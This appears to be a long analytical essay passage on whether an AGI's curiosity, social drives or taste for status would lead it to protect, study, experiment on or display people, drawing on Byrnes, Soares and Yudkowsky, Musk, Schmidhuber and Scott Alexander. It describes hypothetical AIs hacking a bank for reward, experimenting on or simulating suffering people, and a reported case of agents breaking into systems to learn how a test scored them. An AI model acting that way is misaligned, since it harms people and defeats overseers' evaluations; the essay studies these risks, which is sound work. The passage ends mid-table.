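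Social drives are different because a mind can apparently be highly intelligent without the usual ones. Byrnes's main example is high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science, make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. He also mentions autistic people, people with schizophrenia and a patient with no amygdala, all of whom have general intelligence but unusual social drives. These cases don't show that intelligence can develop without any social drives, since Byrnes notes that even sociopaths are more interested in manipulating people than toys.

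He expects developers to take the easiest route, which is to copy the learning part, add curiosity and invent a reward for whatever they want done. An AGI rewarded for increasing a bank balance might work well until it became clever enough to hack the bank. This is partly why *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* predicts that a superintelligence would not care whether people live or die, unless somebody invents a way to prevent this.

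If developers left out the group of drives that includes sympathy and the desire to show off, the AGI would have no interest in trophies or menageries. It could still be curious, with no sympathy to restrain it. Large language models are a separate case, since they may pick up human motives by imitation.

Byrnes hopes that designers will instead learn from human social drives. In *Two paths forward*, another chapter of his introduction, he calls the result a "social-instinct AGI". He warns that raising an AGI in a loving human family would not be enough to make it safe. A child learns kindness from loving parents partly because the child already cares how they feel, and an AGI without social drives would not care.

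### Four social rewards

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes four rewards that people get from one another. The rewards depend on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about us.

| | The other person is not thinking about us | The other person is thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: we want our friends to be happy and not to suffer | Approval reward: we want our friends to like and admire us |
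| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: we want our enemies to suffer | Provocation reward: we want to pick fights with our enemies |

"Friend" here includes anyone we feel warmly towards or look up to. A person can switch quickly between the rows, for example by condemning Genghis Khan for his massacres and admiring his leadership in the same sentence.

Byrnes suggests that one brain circuit produces all four rewards. He described it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and it works roughly like this:

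1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to a face, a voice or a way of walking. Thinking about an absent person can have the same effect.
2. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings. Any feeling that the learning part represents at that moment is its guess about the other person.
3. If the other person is a friend, their pleasure is rewarding and their pain is unpleasant. If they are an enemy, the effect is reversed.
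4. The more important the encounter feels, the stronger the effect. A boss's mood usually affects us more than a neighbour's.

Byrnes doesn't give a formula, but we can summarise the last two steps as

*R* = *s* × *a* × *f*,

where *R* is the reward, *f* is how the other person seems to feel (negative if they are suffering), *a* is how important the encounter feels, and *s* is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. A friend's pain makes *R* negative, and an enemy's pain makes it positive.

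The desire for approval does not need its own circuit. We are most sensitive to other people's feelings when they look us in the eye or call our name, and at those moments they are usually thinking about us. So we learn to want them to feel good *about us*, as well as to feel good in general.

This circuit is a hypothesis, and nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes is very confident that the brain is divided into learning and steering parts, but he calls his account of specific social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". He has also released the work as a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (third version, May 2026).

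The evidence from animals is suggestive but weak. In one experiment, rats freed trapped rats, but only those they were on friendly terms with. This fits the theory, though Byrnes notes that there could be a simpler explanation, such as rats finding each other's happy squeaks rewarding. He found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to spite rats they dislike.

When a commenter suggested psychological tests, Byrnes doubted they would settle much, because he could easily explain either result. This is a weakness in the theory as well as in the tests. If the theory is compatible with almost anything people do, everyday examples that fit it are not strong evidence.

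### How sympathy fails

Even people with strong sympathy don't feel it every time somebody suffers. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail. They might apply, for example, to a laboratory technician looking after a monkey that is in pain after brain surgery.

1. The technician may not think about the monkey. She fills in the feeding log and checks the equipment, so the circuit never fires.
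2. She may think about the monkey without seeing it as anything like a person. If she looks at the implant instead of the face, or thinks of the monkey as a machine that produces data, the circuit still doesn't fire.
3. She may see the monkey as an enemy. It bit her last week, so *s* is negative and its pain is slightly satisfying.
4. She may see it as unimportant. It is one of sixty monkeys and another will soon replace it, so *a* is small and she feels only a little sympathy.
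5. She may think it is comfortable. The monkey is sitting still, so she takes it to be calm. Her sympathy is working normally, but she has the wrong value for *f*.

These failures can be honest mistakes, but Byrnes argues that sympathy also gives people a reason to make them. The monkey's pain is unpleasant for the technician, and she can end that feeling by easing the pain or by no longer noticing it. Without intending to, she may start avoiding the monkey's eyes or telling herself that monkeys don't feel pain as people do.

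Whether the technician helps the monkey or looks away will depend partly on the consequences for her. Helping is easy if a vet can prescribe more painkillers. But if painkillers would spoil the experiment, she could lose her job for helping, and she risks nothing by looking away. Sympathy is therefore most likely to fail in the experiments that hurt animals most, because workers there have the strongest reason to stop feeling it. A very sympathetic technician might be under more pressure to look away than a less sympathetic colleague.

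Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to suffering. His answer includes love, and also anxiety, which keeps drawing our attention back to what worries us. It also includes the desire for approval, because people enjoy imagining that others see them as compassionate. The technician's desire for approval will help the monkey only if the people she admires value compassion. In a laboratory where everybody admires detachment, it could harm the monkey.

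This account fits the finding by Bègue, Vezirian and Bastian that people credit animals with less of a mind when they think of them as laboratory animals, though the finding doesn't show that people do this to avoid discomfort. Harry Harlow is harder to explain on this account, since he studied his monkeys' distress closely for years. He may have had little sympathy for them, or have cared more about the results.

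An AGI with a copy of human sympathy could fail people in the ways that human sympathy fails animals. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes worries that such an AGI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. It might also make the opposite mistake and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Designers would have some control over this, because they could choose what sets off the AGI's sympathy. Byrnes suggests detectors for human faces and speech, and leans towards making the AGI care about people but not animals. It would then treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to. Good detectors would help an AGI recognise people as people, but it would still have a reason to ignore their suffering when that suffering was unpleasant and hard to prevent.

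### Could designers leave out spite, envy and rivalry?

Designers could try to build a kinder AGI by fixing its friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". Schadenfreude and provocation would never arise. Byrnes thinks designers can and should leave both out. An AGI without spite could still stop a bully, because it would sympathise with the victim and plan how to help.

The proposed circuit uses our own feelings to detect other people's, so an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in a person. Byrnes also worries that adult social emotions may depend on one another, so that removing envy, for example, would damage the rest. He thinks designers may have to include spite at a very low level, or only during training.

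Designers might also find a way to build an AGI that doesn't have to feel human emotions itself. An AGI that watched many videos of people would form its own concepts of human emotions, and designers could then find those concepts inside the system and label them. This would be much easier with a complete model of human emotions, which nobody has.

Byrnes used to think of envy as a social drive, but he now sees it as frustrated craving. A child who loves juice feels bad when he sees another child drinking some, and would feel much the same if he found his usual juice missing from his lunch bag. If this is right, designers could not remove envy by editing an AGI's social drives. But an AGI that saw everyone as a friend might not turn its frustration into hostility.

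Rivalry seems to have two sources. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes says people seek prestige mainly because of approval reward, and dominance mainly because of a separate drive to make others afraid. He sees no use for that drive in making an AGI safe, so designers could leave it out.

Leaving out approval reward would be harder, because Byrnes relies on it to restrain sympathy. An AGI with only sympathy would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Most people don't want to treat others like this, partly because approval reward leads them to respect other people's wishes and to take pride in being honest and helpful. If designers want an AGI to have that pride, they may also have to accept some desire for prestige. They would also have to set the strength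 of sympathy so that it has an effect without overwhelming everything else. Byrnes expects a workable range to exist, but he doesn't know where it is.

The four rewards don't fully explain sadism. Schadenfreude is pleasure at an *enemy's* suffering, but the students who chose to kill woodlice in Buckels and colleagues' experiment had no quarrel with the animals. If their enjoyment came from something else, such as the predatory excitement that Nell described, keeping the AGI's setting at "friend" might not prevent that enjoyment. But an AGI would probably lack predatory excitement unless designers copied it or the system learned it by imitating people.

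Differences between people suggest that social drives can vary separately, at least in strength. According to Byrnes, some sociopaths have little sympathy or desire for approval but still want to dominate others. He also thinks that many autistic people have fairly typical levels of compassion but an unusually weak desire to be admired, perhaps because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid the moments that would strengthen that desire. These are rough generalisations about varied groups, and they show only that a drive can be weak, not that it can be absent. We have no good example of a person with ordinary sympathy and no capacity for spite.

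### Does an intelligent mind need to feel curious?

Curiosity is the human drive that Byrnes most expects an AGI to have, but other researchers doubt that it would last. On If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a mind can get all the benefits of curiosity without feeling curious.

Soares's post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things that people call curiosity: the behaviour of investigating whatever is surprising or confusing, the evolved drive that makes animals do this, and the value that people place on discovery for its own sake. A capable AI would need the behaviour, but it would not necessarily have the drive or value discovery for its own sake.

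*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains how an AI could decide what to investigate by calculating the value of information. Suppose an AI has to choose between two materials for a solar cell. Material A is certain to produce 20 units of power. Material B is equally likely to produce 30 units or none, an average of 15. Without testing B, the AI should choose A and get 20. If it tests B first, half the time it will find that B is good and get 30, and the rest of the time it will choose A and get 20. The average is then 25, so the test is worth 5 units. The AI should run the test if it uses less than that, and it doesn't have to enjoy finding out the answer to do so.

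People are often curious about things that have no such value. In Hsee and Ruan's experiment, students clicked pens that might shock them, although knowing which ones did was no use to them.

One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't foresee. For example, someone who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity may find treasure. According to the website, an AI could learn from experience which kinds of oddity are usually worth investigating. It might investigate every strange squawk, but examine discoloured soil only when digging took little effort. It could also adjust this policy much faster than evolution adjusted human curiosity, which still draws people more to stories about Thor than to the mathematics of lightning.

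An AI like this would also stop exploring once doing so no longer helped it reach its goal. The website describes a hypothetical superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, and then make the best one over and over for the rest of time. The AI would have no reason to care about the repetition that would bore a person.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI which started out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation of which questions are worth investigating, because that would waste less effort on useless puzzles. They compare feeling curious to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. You open a car door to get somewhere, such as a shop, and enjoying it would not make you better at shopping.

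This comparison works for an AI that sees curiosity only as a tool, but not for one that values discovery in itself. According to the same page, an AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to find things out would refuse to remove its curiosity, because it would find out less without it. A footnote on the page accounts for this by limiting the prediction to AIs that don't prefer to pursue information in an emotional way.

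A commenter on Soares's post objects that although a superintelligence could use planning to behave curiously, it has to become intelligent first, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way to get there. This is close to Byrnes's reason for including curiosity early in training. Soares and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to, since both think a capable AGI could do without innate curiosity and would still investigate things that help it reach its goals.

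Another commenter doubts that AI needs a curiosity drive even at the start. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills and has only one short life to learn them. Robots could copy skills directly from one another, pool their experience, and learn from the enormous record of what people have already tried. Language models have become very capable mostly by learning from that record, so the objection is a serious challenge to Byrnes's first group of drives. It applies less to brain-like AGI, which by Byrnes's definition has to learn much as a person does.

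### Curiosity in an AGI that is humanlike by design

Soares and Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about AIs whose makers did not try to give them human motives. They accept that designers could build an AI with any human value if they knew how. They also say that a language model might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. So their argument is a good reason to doubt that *every* AGI would be curious in the human sense, but it doesn't rule out such curiosity in a humanlike one.

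For an AGI that is humanlike by design, whether its curiosity would last matters more, and that depends on how much of human curiosity the designers copied. People feel an urge to investigate, but they also approve of that urge, and most would not want to lose it. An AGI with only the urge might willingly replace it with a calculation of what is worth investigating, while one that also valued being curious would have a reason to keep it.

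The difference between instrumental and intrinsic curiosity would matter most when resources are abundant. An AGI with purely instrumental curiosity might be willing to experiment on people, but it would lose interest in them once learning more about them no longer helped with its goals. An AGI with intrinsic curiosity might never lose interest.

Designers may even have a safety reason to keep an AGI curious after training. Byrnes's current favorite plan, which he expects to fail, is to build an AGI that wants to work out the truth about the dangers of superintelligence and explain it to people. To make it honest, he would give it an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. He thinks these feelings are part of why he takes pride in honesty, and he hopes an AGI could develop the same pride. If designers followed this plan, switching off the delight after training might make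 the AGI less honest.

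## Would a curious AGI protect people or experiment on them?

Curiosity has led people to protect some animals and to cut others open. An AGI that stayed curious about people could do either. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber think curiosity would make a superintelligence protect people, or at least leave them alone. Their critics expect it to experiment on people, or to replace them with something it finds more interesting.

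### Why curiosity might protect people

Fortune (2023) reported that when Musk launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would find humanity more interesting than a universe without it, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

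Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to know what becomes of humanity. If it killed everyone, it would gain material for very few extra robots, all much alike, and lose everything it could have learned from people. Musk doesn't expect people to control an AI vastly more intelligent than them, so he relies on its values. He says his plan improves the odds but admits that it may fail.

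More recently, Musk has compared people to chimpanzees. In an interview released in October 2026, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling people, since people rarely go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. The source is a Chinese news report, 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). In December, on a podcast from the magazine *Tablet*, he guessed that aliens might have ignored Earth because they find people too primitive. He likened them to travellers who sail past an island of chimpanzees, take one look and move on, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026).

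Musk is therefore hopeful for two different reasons. A fascinated AI would want humanity to flourish, while an indifferent one wouldn't bother to harm it. If people are safe because the AI is indifferent to them, making it more curious about them could put them in danger.

Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk transcribed by organism.earth, he says his laboratory has long had AIs that set their own goals, as babies and scientists do. He expects their successors to care about where they came from. Scarfe (2025), in *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, summarises his view that superintelligent AI scientists would be fascinated by their origins and would want to protect life, but would be more interested in other AIs and the expansion into space.

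This argument is most convincing as a reason not to wipe people out. Humanity is the only species known to have built an AI, and it is the product of about four billion years of evolution that nobody could repeat exactly. An agent that can't tell what it will want to know in a thousand years has a good reason to keep something so rare. An agent that wants to see how people develop on their own also has to leave them alone, since interfering would spoil the result.

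### Curiosity as a reward

Programmers can give an AI something like curiosity by rewarding it for learning. What it then finds interesting depends on how they measure learning.

The simplest measure is prediction error. Deepak Pathak and three colleagues used it in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Leaving out a constant, their reward is

*r* = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖²,

where *x* is a numerical description of what the agent sees next and *x̂* is its prediction. The more the agent is surprised, the more reward it gets, so it heads for places it can't yet predict. Once it can predict a room, the room stops giving it any reward and it moves on.

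Pathak and colleagues tried this in the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Their agent got no reward for progress in the game, but it learned to get through more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to kill or dodge enemies. The researchers suggested that an agent that keeps dying sees only a small part of the game, which soon stops being surprising. Nobody is hurt when a game character dies, but the agent had learned to kill to see something new.

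This formula fails on random noise. Suppose the agent watches coin tosses and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 however many tosses it has watched. The agent would therefore get reward from watching a screen of static forever. It would get less and less reward from watching people as it got to know them, because people are partly predictable.

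Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Pathak and colleagues reduced it by describing each scene only through features that help the agent work out which action it just took. Static on a distant screen doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so it mostly drops out of the description. But in 2018 Yuri Burda, Pathak and others put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel. The noise now depended on the agent's actions, and the agent took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze.

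Schmidhuber's measure, compression progress, deals with noise better. The agent tries to store everything it has observed in as few bits as possible. Patterns help it do this, because someone who can calculate the time of sunrise doesn't need a list of a thousand sunrises. The reward is the number of bits the agent saves by learning:

*R* = *L*₁ − *L*₂,

where *L*₁ is the length of the record under the agent's old model and *L*₂ is the length of the same record under its improved one. A thousand fair coin tosses take about 1,000 bits both before and after the agent studies them, so static earns it nothing. It also earns nothing from things it already understands completely. Only patterns that it can still learn are worth its attention.

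### What happens when people become predictable

Imagine that an AGI needs 1,000 bits to store its record of human behaviour. It discovers that people favour their relatives, which shortens the record to 700 bits and gives it a reward of 300. With further study it finds a few smaller habits, which shorten the record to 690 bits, for a reward of only 10. Much of what remains may be noise. The AGI can never earn more than 1,000 from this record, so it has to look for new observations.

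Here are three things it might do next, with invented values.

| What the AGI does | Length of the new observations before learning | Length after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps watching people as they are | 100 bits | 95 bits | 5 |
| Studies another AI | 800 bits | 600 bits | 200 |
| Splits up families to see how people react | 500 bits | 350 bits | 150 |

With these values, the AGI would leave people alone and study the other AI. Once it had learned most of what it could from that AI, it would return to studying people and split up families, because people in unfamiliar conditions behave in new ways that have patterns to discover. It would bear the families no ill will, but its reward function includes no penalty for their distress.

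If people kept inventing things, they might stay interesting to the AGI without any interference. Watching them would be the best choice in the table if it were worth 250 bits. Musk is in effect betting that watching would be the best choice, and free people probably do produce more new ideas than prisoners. But a superintelligence might find most of those ideas easy to predict.

Schmidhuber agrees that the interest would fade. The Hindu headlined a 2017 article on his views *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. But he also told the consulting firm BCG that superintelligent AIs would mostly be interested in one another, as frogs are in other frogs. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that AIs will be fascinated by life at first and will want to understand it completely, but once they do, they will lose interest and turn to their own kind.

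He finds this reassuring. He told BCG that people are cleverer than ants but don't set out to kill them all, and that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. A 2022 estimate put the ants' weight closer to a fifth of humanity's, but that is still about 20 quadrillion ants. The danger is greater while the fascination lasts, just as a student may dissect a frog in the spring and have forgotten about frogs by the summer.

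### Watching, experimenting and control groups

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Musk in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI could be deeply interested in people without wanting them to be happy. It might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

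A curious AGI would want to run controlled experiments because observation alone often can't show what causes what. Suppose it wants to know whether loneliness shortens people's lives. Lonely people do die younger on average, but illness can both shorten lives and make people lonely. If the AGI randomly assigned 10,000 people to live in isolation and 10,000 to live normally, the two groups would be alike in almost every other way, so comparing their lifespans would answer the question. Human researchers don't do this because it would be monstrous. An AGI with curiosity but no sympathy wouldn't have that reason to hold back.

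People have wanted to run experiments like this too. According to the thirteenth-century friar Salimbene, the emperor Frederick II, who gave Henry III his big cats, had nurses raise infants without speaking to them to find out what language the children would speak, and all of them died. Salimbene disliked Frederick and may have made the story up. Scholars still call this the "forbidden experiment", and nobody has found another way to get a clear answer.

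A superintelligence would need fewer experiments than human scientists do. Eight billion people already live in very different conditions, and accidents and new laws often affect some of them and not others almost at random. Economists have learned a great deal from such natural experiments, and a superintelligence with better records could learn much more. It would then lose many of its reasons to experiment on people, but not its reason to create conditions that nobody has ever lived in, if it was curious about them.

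An AGI that wanted to see how people develop naturally would also have a reason not to help them. The doctors in the Tuskegee syphilis study withheld penicillin for a similar reason, and such an AGI might watch a plague spread instead of stopping it.

Alexander also expects an AI to lose interest in human happiness. He writes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to tests such as how long a rat struggles before it drowns. This pattern matches the worked example, in which a second round of study gives the AGI 10 bits instead of 300.

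He thinks understanding the universe is an admirable goal for an AI but can't be the whole safety plan. He would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started cutting people open. An AI whose only goal was curiosity would have no reason to stop.

### More interesting things than people

Musk compares people with rocks and with identical robots. Patel objected that an AI might be able to turn people into something more interesting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things*. An AI that found identical robots dull could make them different from one another. For curiosity to protect them, people would have to be more interesting than anything the AI could make, which is much harder than being more interesting than Mars.

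Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky apply this to almost any drive in If Anyone Builds It's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*. They take an AI that loves symmetry as their example. People are fairly symmetrical, so one might hope that the AI would keep them. Their argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI will look for the arrangement of matter that satisfies its drive best.
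2. That arrangement is very unlikely to contain people, because other objects are more symmetrical.
3. Even if the AI had to use people, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies cheaply.
4. So people will live well only if the AI cares at least a little about people themselves.

They think the same applies to truth and beauty, which sound kinder than symmetry but aren't. Their evidence for the third step is how farmers treat chickens. Farmers couldn't get eggs more cheaply without hens, so they kept the hens, but they bred them to lay faster and housed them in miserable conditions. The pressure to treat hens better comes from people who care about hens as well as the price of eggs.

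Another page on the site, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, considers an AI that values humanity as part of its own history. Such an AI might keep preserved brains or a digital record instead of living people. Human collectors have done something similar. By the 1840s the great auk, a flightless seabird, had become rare, which made collectors more eager to own dead specimens. In 1844 hunters in Iceland killed the last known breeding pair for a dealer.

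The efficiency argument is strong for an AI with a single drive that it never stops trying to satisfy, but weaker for a humanlike AGI, which would have several drives and might often settle for less than the best. A woman who loves birdsong doesn't usually replace the birds in her garden with loudspeakers, even if they would be louder and more reliable. She probably likes the birds as well as the song. An AGI might become attached to particular people in the same way, but then its affection would protect them rather than its curiosity.

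Mowshowitz and Alexander both worry that an AI could gain understanding by making the world simpler. Mowshowitz points out that the easiest way to know where humanity is going is to make sure it goes nowhere. Alexander imagines an AI that learned in training to want to know about every atom in the solar system, and then emptied the solar system so there would be nothing left to know.

This is a serious problem for an AI whose goal is to *have* complete knowledge, but less of one under Schmidhuber's formula, which rewards an AI for *gaining* knowledge. Such an AI would get no further reward from an empty solar system. Curiosity and understanding, which Musk tends to treat as the same goal, lead to opposite behaviour in this case.

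Musk has also suggested that an AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action, according to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Tablet* podcast. This goal largely avoids the objection about efficiency, because the AI couldn't meet it by replacing people with something else.

It would still be hard to make an AI want exactly that. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler". Soares and Yudkowsky take this as evidence that nobody knows how to give an AI precise desires. The episode shows only that developers can get something very different from what they asked for, since the instruction wasn't an attempt to train Grok to be curious.

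### How people have treated chimpanzees

Musk is right that people could wipe out chimpanzees and have not done so. Laws protect chimpanzees, and conservationists estimate that between 170,000 and 300,000 live in the wild. But the western subspecies declined by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, mainly because of hunting, farming and logging. Most of that harm came from people who wanted food, land or income, so it is weak evidence of how an AGI with abundant resources would treat people.

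The chimpanzees that people have studied are a better comparison. In 2008, Sophie Köndgen and her colleagues reported that the presence of researchers in Taï National Park in Ivory Coast protected chimpanzees by keeping poachers away. They also found that chimpanzees there had died after catching respiratory viruses from people. The scientists at Taï wanted the animals to live but still put them in danger by coming close enough to watch.

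Chimpanzees fared much worse in laboratories. The US Air Force started a colony in the 1950s with young animals captured in Africa and used them to test what space flight would do to a human body. Later, American researchers infected chimpanzees with hepatitis and HIV. The government expanded breeding in 1986 for AIDS research, but chimpanzees infected with HIV rarely became ill. In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine counted 937 chimpanzees in American research facilities and concluded that most of the current research on them was unnecessary. The National Institutes of Health announced in 2015 that it would retire all its remaining chimpanzees.

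Most of this research was meant to protect human health, so it doesn't show what curiosity does by itself. It does show that many individuals can be experimented on even when most are left alone. The 937 chimpanzees were equal in number to 0.3% to 0.6% of the wild population. The same share of eight billion people would be 25 to 45 million. There is no reason to expect an AGI to choose that share, but it could run the largest human experiment in history while leaving more than 99% of people alone.

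Curiosity doesn't explain why people protected some chimpanzees and infected others with hepatitis. Jane Goodall, who began studying wild chimpanzees in Tanzania in 1960, was at least as curious about them as any laboratory scientist. She also grew fond of them, gave them names and spent decades campaigning for them. The American experiments ended because enough people shared her sympathy and researchers had other methods for most of the work. An AGI with Goodall's curiosity but not her affection might have learned just as much about chimpanzees without trying to protect them.

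### Studying people for other reasons

An AGI might experiment on people even if it didn't find them interesting. It might want to know whether they would try to switch it off, or how to win them over. An AGI would probably have this kind of instrumental curiosity in any case.

Current AI systems already seek information in this way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in breaking into another company's systems seemed mainly to be trying to find out how a test scored them. This is weak evidence of intrinsic curiosity, because the information could help them get a higher score. The evidence would be stronger if they had taken such risks to learn something useless to them, as the students did in Hsee and Ruan's pen experiment.

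An AGI with a lot of computing power might prefer to study simulated people. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand real people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations, because keeping a whole society intact is an inefficient way to study it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related danger that he called "mind crime". An AI might create huge numbers of conscious simulated minds to learn about human psychology, then delete them.

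Whether simulated minds could suffer is an open question in philosophy, but it probably depends on how detailed they are. An AGI that wanted to predict traffic could use simulated people as simple as the residents of the computer game *SimCity*, who are little more than a set of travel preferences. If it wanted to know how a mother responds to the death of her child, it might need a simulation that did much of what a grieving brain does. Harry Harlow's experiments on monkeys raised the same problem, because the monkeys were useful for their resemblance to children, which was also a reason to think they could suffer.

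Simulating people could cause a very large amount of suffering. Suppose an AGI simulates a person 10,000 times before each of 1,000 decisions, and each simulation includes one hour of distress. Predicting that one person's behaviour would then cause 10 million hours of distress, or more than 1,100 years.

In *A Typology of S-Risks* (2018), Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, calls suffering "incidental" when it is a by-product of an efficient way to reach some other goal. One of his examples is suffering that an agent causes to gain information, as in animal experiments or simulations of minds that can feel. He separates this from cases in which the agent wants to cause harm. His category covers both intrinsic and instrumental curiosity, because the agent's reason for wanting the information makes no difference to the victim.

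Baumann includes agents that would prefer a harmless method but aren't willing to spend extra time or resources on it. Abundance could change what these agents do. An AGI with few resources might run whichever simulation used the least, even if it caused suffering, while one with plenty could wait, use a less detailed model or ask people for their consent. But it would do so only if it cared at least a little about the people it was studying.

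## Would an AGI harm people for status or keep them on display?

An AGI that harmed people for status would need somebody to notice, whereas one that experimented on them out of curiosity could do it in secret. Nobody has observed an AGI competing for status, so predictions about how it would do so are conjecture, based on theories of human behaviour and a few experiments with much simpler AI systems.

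### What an AGI would need for a status signal

A trophy hunter can prove his wealth with a dead lion because he has an audience whose esteem he wants, poorer people can't afford the hunt, and the audience can see the result. The same conditions would have to hold for an AGI to signal its status by harming people or keeping them on display.

Whether an AGI would want to be admired depends on its drives. One that only wanted to design better solar cells might look after its reputation while it needed help, but would have no use for admiration once it could manage alone. A humanlike AGI might enjoy admiration for its own sake, and having plenty of resources would not change that.

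It is harder to find a status signal that would require an AGI to sacrifice something. If every AGI could give away a large amount of gold without missing it, doing so would not distinguish one AGI from another.

AGIs might not need costly signals. Signals are useful when a quality is hidden, and one AGI could test another's intelligence by giving it a hard problem. But rivals might keep their resources and intentions secret for fear of attack, so signals might still be useful. A humanlike AGI might also enjoy display even if it didn't need to prove anything, as a hunter can enjoy a difficult hunt without thinking about his reputation.

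### If the audience is people

Most people are horrified when they see others harmed, so an AGI that wanted humanity's admiration would do much better by curing diseases.

But few people want everybody's esteem. Public hangings drew large crowds in Britain until 1868, and governments have often won popularity by hurting foreigners or minorities. An AGI that cared mainly about the opinion of one nation or movement could gain status by harming that group's opponents.

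Steven Byrnes's theory of approval reward, the pleasure we get when people we like or admire think well of us, suggests how an AGI could harm people for status even without spite. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. Carol can please Doris by being honest, but also by getting angry at Ella for lying. A reader objected that this explains why punishment continues but not how it starts, because punishing a liar shows a love of honesty only if people already expect honest people to punish liars. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for other reasons, such as not getting what they want. Others learn that anger is a sign of what someone cares about, and anger can then win approval. An AGI that learned from people would find this pattern already in place.

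An AGI might also harm people for some other reason and hide it to protect its reputation, because wanting esteem would deter it only from harm that the people it wants to impress might discover.

### If the audience is other AGIs

An AGI that wanted only the respect of other AGIs would have less reason to care what people thought. Such AGIs could then use people to compete with one another, as Balinese men used fighting cocks.

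Dog shows are a gentler comparison because most owners love their dogs. To win prizes and attract buyers, breeders have selected for wrinkled skin and for flat faces that can make it hard for a dog to breathe. In 2022, researchers at the Royal Veterinary College in London reported that pugs had nearly twice the odds of other dogs of having at least one health disorder in a year. AGIs that were fond of people might similarly breed or alter them to suit a fashion.

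Competition for status could also be good for people. Renaissance princes competed partly by paying painters and architects, and AGIs might compete to run the healthiest city. Costly signalling theory doesn't predict whether AGIs would compete in helpful or harmful ways, because a signal can involve the necessary resources or risk without being cruel. The outcome would depend on what AGIs admire, which nobody knows.

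The theory gives one reason to doubt that AGIs would hurt people to impress one another. Any superintelligence could kill a defenceless person, so doing it would impress other AGIs no more than shooting a hen impresses hunters. Harming people would work as a signal only if it were difficult, and strong protection could make it difficult. If powerful guardians defended humanity, most AGIs would leave people alone, but one that got past the guardians would have demonstrated its ability.

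### What stays scarce when goods do not

Rank would stay scarce among AGIs, as it does among very rich people. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things "positional goods" in 1976.

Abundance could make competition for rank use up more resources. In a simple model that economists use for contests, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everything the rivals spend. If *n* equal rivals compete, each does best by using

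*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*k*)

units of some resource, where *V* is the value of winning and *k* is the cost of a unit. With two rivals, a prize worth 100 and a cost of 1, each uses 25 units. If technology cuts the cost to 0.01, each uses 2,500 units, and their chances are still even. If the resource were land or energy that people needed, people could suffer from a contest that had nothing to do with them.

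The model assumes that the AGIs care a lot about winning and can't agree to stop. An AGI with only a mild desire for rank would have a low *V* and spend little. Rivals could also agree to compete at something harmless, as people do in chess.

Originals are also scarce, because even an AGI that could copy a painting perfectly could not make a second original. Human collectors pay far more for the original. Similarly, an AGI might create or simulate new people, but it could not make more people who had been alive before the first AGI. If AGIs valued authenticity as collectors do, they could come to prize those people as possessions. They would then have a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily a reason to free them.

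### Experiments with competing AI systems

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained competing language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

| Contest | Gain from training | Change in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
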